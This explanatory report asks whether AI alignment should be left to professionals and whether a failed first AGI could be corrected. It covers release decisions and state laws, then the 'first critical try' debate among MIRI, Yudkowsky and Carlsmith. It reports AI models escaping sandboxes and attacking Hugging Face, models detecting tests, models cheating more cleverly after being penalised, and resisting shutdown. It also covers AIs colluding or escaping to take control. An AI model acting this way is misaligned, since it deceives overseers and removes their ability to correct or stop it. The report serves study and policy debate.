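# Whether AI alignment should be left to AI professionals, and whether a failed first AGI would leave a second chance

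## What alignment involves and who decides about it now

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Much of the concern is about systems more capable than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. There is no agreed test for when a system qualifies as either. On 29 September 2026 President Trump directed US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That usage covers AI of any ability, but the disputes about alignment concern superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

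This report addresses two questions. The first is whether the job of making advanced AI safe should belong to those who build and study it, or whether the wider public should share in the work and the decisions. The second is whether a badly flawed first AGI could be fixed. Some people expect that its makers could patch it and release it again, as they do with ordinary software, while others expect that the failure itself would remove the chance to do so.

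### From training to release

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting how a piece of text continues. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers and actions that the developer prefers. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, which is a large part of why alignment is a research problem. A model can score well in training for reasons its trainers did not intend, and the difference may show only in situations that were not part of its training.

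After training a model, a company tests it, uses it internally and then releases it. The precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, follow roughly this order: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. Deployment means putting a system to real use, so it starts before launch. During internal deployment, staff may give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat channels, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post by IT之家.

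A serious failure can therefore happen before any customer uses the system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models being tested in an isolated environment had found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A model can also pass its tests and still fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited number of staff. Their use revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned.

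Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. The policy commentator Dave Kasten pointed out in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*, in the newsletter Transformer).

### Who the professionals are

AI professionals are people who build, test or study AI for a living, and they have quite different things at stake. Researchers at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models of its time) see the most evidence, and the company pays their salaries. Its executives are responsible for revenue and competitiveness as well as safety. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models for eleven days in the autumn of 2026. The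 company said that it had lost ground to competitors as a result, and that it had gone ahead with the halt without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards.

Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the company to give them access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the terms Apollo published, six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,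 welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Government specialists in the United States work mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA). CAISI tests models, and the NSA judges how dangerous their hacking abilities are. The NSA is also a customer, and it reportedly uses Mythos in offensive cyber operations, according to Transformer. It therefore has reasons to want powerful models as well as safe ones. Academics have more freedom to publish than any of these groups but usually much less access.

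People also move between the groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, examines California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its contributor notes list one writer as being at Anthropic by the time of publication, another at a California state agency, and one adviser at OpenAI.

### Three decisions under one word

Talk of "solving alignment" runs together three decisions that need different things from the people who make them.

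One question, how to make a system do what someone intends, is technical. It includes choosing training methods, tests and monitoring, and experiments can settle much of it.

Someone must also decide how much risk to accept before going ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks. Tests can help estimate a risk, but they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. California's legislators had to make a similar choice when they defined catastrophic risk. They set the threshold at death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or damage above $1 billion, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

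The remaining decision is what aims the system should serve. A system can do exactly what its owner intends while everyone else objects. Developers make this decision partly through a model constitution, a statement of the values and rules they train a model to follow. Legislatures have begun to decide parts of it too. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that will, from June 2027, restrict manipulative or flattering chatbot replies to minors, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

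Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what humans can understand. According to InfoCom, they believe society should decide how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed human intelligence.

### What "left to professionals" and "public involvement" can mean

"Leave it to the professionals" can mean that professionals should do the work or that they should have the final say. A patient leaves an operation to the surgeon but still decides whether to consent to it. Few people want amateurs designing training runs; the dispute is mostly over who has the final say. OpenAI itself has argued on paper that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make AI safety decisions. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes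 this position to both real concern and business interest, since compulsory government reviews would favour large, well-funded firms.

Public involvement is at least as loose a phrase. It can mean any of the following:

- Getting information. New York's law will require developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
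- Giving an opinion when officials ask for one. Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations along with the companies.
- Electing and lobbying lawmakers. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
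- Sitting on a body that decides. A citizens' assembly, whose members a lottery picks from the general population, would be one if its verdict were binding. Nothing of the kind has a part in American release decisions.
- Joining the work, for instance by hunting for faults in models or helping to write the rules that a model follows. New York will let members of the public report suspected incidents to the state, which is a modest version of this.

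Only a vote or a seat on a deciding body gives a person any share in the final decision. Someone can be fully informed and answer every consultation but still have no power to stop a decision.

### Who decides on a release at the end of 2026

In the United States, the company mostly makes the decision itself. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026).

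The framework that sets out this arrangement dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is rewriting its rules. In August 2026 the company described the original version, largely written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. The safety check is moving from release back towards training, which makes sense given where the failures of 2026 happened.

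Developers choose whether to involve the federal government. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The framework is narrower than a general safety review because it applies only to "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director designates using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. A badly misaligned model with weaker cyber capabilities could therefore fall outside it. The order also expressly creates no power to require a licence.

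The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it. CAISI runs a separate, older programme of voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to join, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

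This may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that officials intervened twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

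On 29 September six companies also signed a one-page White House Accord. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The Accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Most of what the companies promised is still to come. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

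Binding duties come from the laws of three states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises these laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Ziosi and co-writers explain that the law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify their claims. The bar for a reportable incident is high, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for ways to extend reporting to cases where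 developers lose control of a model. The recommendations he released on 18 November, which are not yet law, go further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom has already signed two bills that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

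New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date through a portal the state opened on 10 November. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also applies before a model is released, since large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, currently every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

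Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California law and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough, as Transformer noted when comparing SB 315 with a stricter federal draft.

The federal government may still override some of this. So far it has tried through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is being revised to let stronger state rules stand.

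For now, executives have the final say over most releases, though federal officials sometimes pressure them. The public's ways of correcting a bad decision mostly work after the fact. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. Fines, incident reports and elections also come after something has gone wrong.

All of these assume that courts, regulators and voters can still act after the failure. If they could still act after a failed AGI, choosing the wrong people to decide would lead to damage that had to be repaired, but others could make the next decision. If they could not, nobody else could take over the decision later, so it would matter far more who made it before the system ran and what they knew. Whether there would be a second chance therefore affects how much is at stake in choosing who decides, though it does not by itself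 favour the professionals or the public.

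## The argument that a failed first AGI may allow no second try

Programmers repair faulty software so routinely that it is easy to overlook what makes repair possible. Suppose a banking app miscalculates interest. A customer notices and complains, a programmer corrects the faulty line, and customers' phones install the new version overnight. The bank refunds the difference. Nobody had to get the app right the first time, because four conditions held:

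- The fault showed itself.
- People survived it and were still in a position to act.
- The software accepted the repair. Nothing in the old code worked to keep the programmer out.
- The bank could reach the faulty copies and replace them.

A misaligned AI system could break all four if it were capable enough.

### How each condition could fail

A misaligned system may not look faulty. If it can tell when people are testing it, and they would retrain it if they discovered its aims, then behaving well in tests helps it keep those aims, whatever they are. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of alignment, though it does not show that Astra was hiding anything.

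Correcting the faults that testers do find can also backfire. Models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to a summary of lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). A developer who penalises a model and reruns the test may therefore learn only that the model no longer misbehaves where the test can detect it, whereas rerunning a test after fixing an ordinary software bug usually shows whether the bug is gone.

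Survival is the condition for a second try that people most take for granted. Software faults have killed people before, and engineers then investigated and changed the design. That process fails only if the damage leaves nobody able to carry it out, whether through extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If AI systems controlled the computers, factories and weapons that people depend on, the survivors might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to do anything about it.

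The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, uses the chess program Stockfish to explain why a system would resist repair. If an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish finds another way to win, and nothing the opponent does will make it drop the goal of winning. This persistence doesn't require human-like desires. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a system pursuing long-term goals in the real world with the same persistence would treat any change to its goal as an obstacle, since a system with a new goal would no longer achieve the old one. It would treat a shutdown the same way.

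The natural remedy is to design the system so that it does not mind a shutdown, and this turns out to be awkward. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, summarise a result about systems that maximise utility, a number that says how good each outcome is. Imagine that such a system has an off button:

- If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the system has reason to stop people from pressing the button.
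- If shutdown scores higher, the system has reason to make them press it.
- If the scores are equal, the system has reason to gamble. It can take large risks, keep the good results and get people to switch it off after the bad ones.

The result covers only utility maximisers. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not obviously maximise utility, and that it is unclear whether a generally intelligent AI would have to.

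Whether developers can recall a faulty model depends on where its copies are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and may not know how many copies of the old one exist. A recall can therefore be impossible even if the model does nothing to prevent it. The same would be true of a hosted model that had copied its weights to outside computers.

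Still, people could survive the release of a flawed model that nobody can recall. If the model is weak, or people can defend themselves against it, its flaws are a lasting nuisance. They are much more serious if the model can also hide its aims and overpower the people who object to them.

People could still repair the failures of 2026, though not comfortably. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), looking back on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a year after its publication, describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. People found out and responded, but by their account outsiders learned only in August that the affair was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. Christiano's lectures compare the attack with an attempted takeover. In his view, it followed almost the same course, and the main differences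 were that the attackers did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or seek full control.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point an AI system, or several acting together, will be able to take control from humanity if it tries.
2. Every test before that point takes place under different conditions, because the system in the test could not succeed at a takeover.
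3. A misaligned system that plans ahead has reason to hide its aims and to resist repair.
4. If such a system takes control, the people who would have repaired it are dead or powerless.
5. So the first case that counts comes without feedback from any earlier case of its kind.

A case of this sort is a critical try: a use of AI in which nobody could undo a failure of alignment.

The claim that AI will one day be able to take over does not specify when. MIRI supports it partly with the speed at which computers have overtaken people once they could do a task at all. In Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This is good evidence that AI need not stop at human ability, but weaker evidence that greater ability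 would be enough to overpower humanity. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls that second question unsettled, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Most of the dispute is over how much safety tests can show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares divide the history of AI into a Before and an After. In the Before, AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. In the After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to deciding whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator. You could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him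 the real job, so you would learn little from his good conduct about what he would do with an army.

The supplement also discusses ways around the problem. Developers could trick a weaker system into believing that it had a chance to seize power, to see what it did. But a system that falls for the trick is not the kind they are worried about, and being told that it has a weapon is different from having built one. Developers could instead study a system's inner workings and predict how it would behave if the chance were real. That prediction would depend on a theory of how the system thinks, which could not be properly tested until the chance arrived. If the system had designed smarter successors by then, the theory would have to hold for them as well.

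The conditions differ almost by definition, but whether they differ in ways that matter is a separate question. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one sceptic remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Another participant answered that an AI would have an incentive to turn on people if it could confidently take over, and mostly would not otherwise. Moving a machine to another country creates no such incentive. The answer is partly persuasive, but it assumes that the AI is already misaligned and weighing its options. If training had produced a system that did not pursue power, a new opportunity to take over would matter much less.

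A misaligned system might also fail to hide, either because it is clumsy or because it gambles on a takeover with a 10% chance of success before a stronger AI replaces it. That would be a warning shot, a harmful but survivable failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against counting on one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last, so people will have stopped treating such attempts as news by the time one works.

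The argument's conclusion is that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but cannot observe a misaligned system that had a real chance of taking control and then go back and fix it. A superintelligence could still be wrong about something important and let people correct it. Only faults that lead it to take or keep control would end the chance of repair. Critics sometimes take the conclusion to be broader than this.

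The critical moment could also come during a test, before any public release. The attack on Hugging Face and another that Britain's AI Security Institute launched by accident both came out of tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. People might not recognise the first critical try until afterwards, if at all.

### How the argument developed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is an early version of the argument, and Burden and colleagues, who trace this history, treat it as a hint of the risk. Good did not say what would happen if people built a machine that was not docile and wanted to try again.

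In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some disasters would allow no second try. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People had learned to live with dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error. That approach would not work for existential risks, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before it did any harm.

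Bostrom's earliest man-made example was the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people can act only on what they know when they decide. The test also shows that a critical try can go well, though this one did partly because the physics was favorable.

That paper discusses superintelligence only briefly. Bostrom imagined programmers giving a machine the wrong goal by mistake. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The error there is in the instructions, but MIRI now thinks the problem is more basic. In its view, developers cannot yet give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, however carefully they word it, because good behaviour in training does not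 reveal what a system is pursuing.

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI to build safe advanced AI. By June 2022 he was much gloomier, and published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons for expecting disaster. The third was that people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He allowed that they could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but was very pessimistic about how far it would carry over. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky tended to conflate the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn little about alignment before it, though one can accept the first claim without the second.

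The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the argument to a wide readership. One reviewer, Adler, summed it up as the idea that aligning superintelligence might be a one-strike-and-you're-out kind of science. In most dangerous research, a failed pilot project badly harms the people involved, but their colleagues carry on and learn from it. A failed attempt at superintelligence might leave no colleagues to carry on.

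By late 2026 people well outside MIRI were saying something similar. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that several of the most basic disagreements about AI will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. If so, the experts lack feedback just as the engineers do, since the evidence showing which of them was right might arrive only with the disaster. Christiano also now describes the odds as something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. They all broadly agree that some failures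 would be final, but disagree about how likely one is.

### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky thought people kept misunderstanding him, and on 4 May 2026 he published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a long essay on the single point that some projects allow no second try (Yudkowsky, 2026). He uses "ASI" for artificial superintelligence and "Murphy's curses" for features of a project that make things unusually likely to go wrong. Two of his three main cases are space probes, and the other is a war.

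#### Viking 1 and inaccessibility

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had foreseen that something would need fixing and had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery. According to Yudkowsky, the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including one to undo the mistake. NASA never regained contact.

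Yudkowsky calls the difficulty here inaccessibility. The radio link gave engineers a way to repair the lander, but the lander was still on another planet, where no mechanic could reach it. He compares the link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the plane up without removing its weight. When the link broke, the engineers could no longer repair the lander. For AI, the repair channels include retraining, monitoring and the off switch. These may work well for years, but the worrying fault is one that disables them.

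#### Mars Observer and novelty

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the relevant physics almost perfectly. Yudkowsky says that without these advantages the mission would have failed much sooner. But no ground test reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

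Yudkowsky thinks this difficulty of novelty is far worse for AI, because developers understand what happens inside their models much less than NASA understood valves and gases. He compares the developers to medieval alchemists, who also had many observations and working recipes but could not predict which new recipe would work.

#### The Maginot Line and ruin

From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. French commanders left gaps where they judged the risk low. They expected an army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give France time to bring up troops. In 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell before it could apply what it had just learned. Yudkowsky calls this difficulty "ruin", after gambler's ruin, in which someone who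 keeps betting everything ends up with nothing left to bet.

The Maginot Line fits his argument the least well of his examples. He mentions that French commanders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes, so they failed partly because they did not use the feedback they had. France also recovered its independence four years later because other countries were still fighting, and humanity could not expect a rescue of that kind.

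Three failures chosen to illustrate a point cannot show how often one-try projects fail, and Yudkowsky does not claim that they do. He says that space probes succeed more often than not. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also grants that engineers sometimes get things right the first time, when they have reliable tools and theories that predict well. The three cases do show that a project can be lost for good even when it has a repair channel, a long record of related work and a carefully reasoned plan.

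### The fallacy of composition, and how far the charge goes

Much of *Irretrievability* answers people who deny that alignment is a one-try problem. Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who says that the coming war will offer plenty of tries, because French soldiers will clash with German soldiers many times and France can survive the loss of any one soldier. The official commits a fallacy of composition by inferring that the whole is recoverable because many of its parts are. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a shoe company, whose founders can redesign a shoe as often as they like but usually get only one try at making the company succeed before the money runs out.

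Yudkowsky makes a similar reply to people who expect AI to improve gradually. The German army also crossed the border gradually, one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the next. Others propose having several superintelligences watch each other. That plan would also have to work the first time, and he expects the systems to make deals with each other that leave people out.

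Yudkowsky's main claim about AI itself is that any theory of how to survive a dangerous AI has to come from experiments on AIs that were not dangerous enough to kill everyone. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, even if they don't change in between, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. A superintelligence would differ from earlier AIs in ability as well as opportunity. He therefore challenges his opponents to argue openly that the step from today's AI to superintelligence is smaller than the step from NASA's test chambers to space.

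He concludes that nobody should attempt it with anything like present methods. Good engineers succeed at one-try projects partly by refusing the hopeless ones. An aerospace engineer asked to design a highly contagious virus that safely makes people immortal would say no, because there is no adequate theory of what such a virus would look like. Careful procedures help only when there is already a sound idea to put into practice.

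The charge of composition applies to anyone who says that many small tests make the whole project safe to fail, but not to someone who says that small tests can teach people enough to pass the large one. Most of the informed critics who replied beneath the essay hold a version of the second view. One of them accepted that there will be critical tries but thought that work with weaker AIs could substantially lower the chance of catastrophe, through alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and using those same AIs to do safety research. This critic found nothing in the essay about how much such work would help. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, only that they would learn enough. Both points seem right, and the remaining disagreement is over how much people can learn and prepare using weaker AIs, which three historical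 analogies cannot settle.

Another reply was that there may be more than one critical try. The critical try might be the first time that AIs could take over if they all conspired, the whole project of handing safety work over to AI, or the superintelligence that those AIs later build. If all of these count, people have to get through several critical tries in a row.

### What the number of tries does to the odds

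More tries can help or hurt, depending on whether people need one success or an unbroken run of them.

A design with a 30% chance of failing has a 70% chance of success if people get only one try. If failure is survivable and they get four independent tries, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, so the chance of at least one success is 99.2%. Ordinary engineering works like this, and the odds are usually better because engineers learn from each failure, which makes the next attempt less likely to fail.

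Critical tries work the other way round, because a single failure ends the series. If each of five successive tries has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance of getting through all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Tries | At least one success, each try 70% likely to work | No failure at all, each try 95% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 81% |
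| 5 | 99.8% | 77% |

Both columns assume that the tries are independent, but real ones might not be. If one hidden flaw caused every attempt to fail, four tries would be hardly better than one. For critical tries, a shared cause can raise the chance of survival. If the same alignment method either works for all five systems or for none, the chance of getting through is 95% rather than 77%. The chance of survival also depends on whether the risk falls over time. If the first critical try carried a 5% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving the whole series would stay above 90% however long it went on. At a constant 5% risk, the chance of surviving fifty tries would be about 8%.

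Success can still be likely with only one try. The design in the first example succeeds 70% of the time, and a safer design could succeed 99% of the time. But developers can't make up for an unreliable design by trying again. To match the 99.2% success rate that four tries give, a design with only one try would need a failure rate of 0.8% instead of 30%, about 37 times lower. This arithmetic doesn't show how close AI developers are to that rate, which depends on how hard alignment is and how much people can learn from the failures they survive.

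## The argument that AI failures can be survived and corrected

Most people who expect to correct AI's failures accept that some future system could do irreparable harm. They argue that many smaller failures will come first. If people learn enough from those, they can have methods that work by the time AI becomes that dangerous, or ensure that no AI is ever in a position to take over.

### Carlsmith on "first critical tries"

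The phrase "first critical try" covers many harmless acts, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try that relies on the assumption that the water isn't poisoned. If the assumption is false, the drinker won't get to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because the water is almost certainly safe. A small science experiment beside a supervolcano would also be a critical try, because there would be no second experiment if it set off an eruption that killed everyone. That is a poor reason to cancel the experiment if the evidence makes an eruption extremely unlikely.

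Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from an existential disaster afterwards is true by definition, so it can't show that any particular disaster is likely. A critical try becomes alarming when it also has a good chance of failing, and Carlsmith thinks this may well be the case for AI alignment.

People can still learn from failures short of catastrophe. For instance, they might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what it did. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The first moon landing succeeded after years of work in settings where mistakes did less harm but conditions were similar enough to a landing for the lessons to apply.

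Like Christiano, Carlsmith separates the need to succeed on the first critical try from the question of how much people can learn before it. For him, much of the worry about AI depends on whether developers can rehearse as NASA did. Rehearsals would be much less useful if the AIs were working to defeat them.

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could disempower all of humanity if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do.

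### Four ways for AIs to gain the advantage

A single AI might be able to take over without help from any other, which Carlsmith calls a unilateral advantage. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about such a system, Sable, which steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and turns itself into a superintelligence. In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), the journalist Jakub Kraus treats the obstacles Sable faces as chances to stop it. Companies could guard weights better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check a stronger system's memory and emails for signs of malice. Carlsmith thinks people could avoid unilateral advantages altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one AI. That would be much harder if one system started far ahead or improved itself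 very quickly.

Keeping the world that strong may require AI. It might take another superintelligence to stop a superintelligent hacker, or another AI-run army to stop an AI-run army. If the attacking and defending AIs then joined forces, they might overpower everyone else. Carlsmith calls this a coordination advantage, and he thinks some group of AIs will probably have one eventually if development continues unabated. Developers could delay it by building defences from tools that aren't agents, or whose behaviour people can verify. They could also prevent AIs from communicating privately to agree on a plan. He thinks preventing this may be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but hard to maintain against far more capable systems whose dealings people could not follow.

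AIs could take control away from people without cooperating. For example, an agent might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across servers in one country, and a few days later another agent might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If enough agents did this within a short period, people could lose control even while the agents fought each other. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage. A war or natural disaster could give many agents the same opportunity, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to act before people cracked down. Carlsmith considers this kind of advantage even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting off communication between AIs would not prevent it.

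If two agents escaped six months apart, people would have time to contain the first before dealing with the second. AIs have a long-term correlation advantage if escapes that far apart would still add up to a loss of control. That would be very dangerous, because the AIs would not have to act at nearly the same time. But it is also easier to prevent than a short-term advantage, because people have longer to notice and correct each escape.

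The 2026 incidents looked like a mild case of correlated failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations during tests, according to eWeek. None came close to making people lose control of AI. But similar faults at three rival companies suggest that having several developers does not give humanity several independent chances.

Some groups of people already have something like a coordination advantage, at least within single countries. For example, an army could often overthrow its own government if enough soldiers agreed. Carlsmith asks how much people accept this because they trust such groups' motives, and how much because of other checks, which might not restrain AIs.

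### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between the Before and the After. If AI systems become more capable gradually, each one resembles the last, and a method that worked on one has a fair chance of working on the next.

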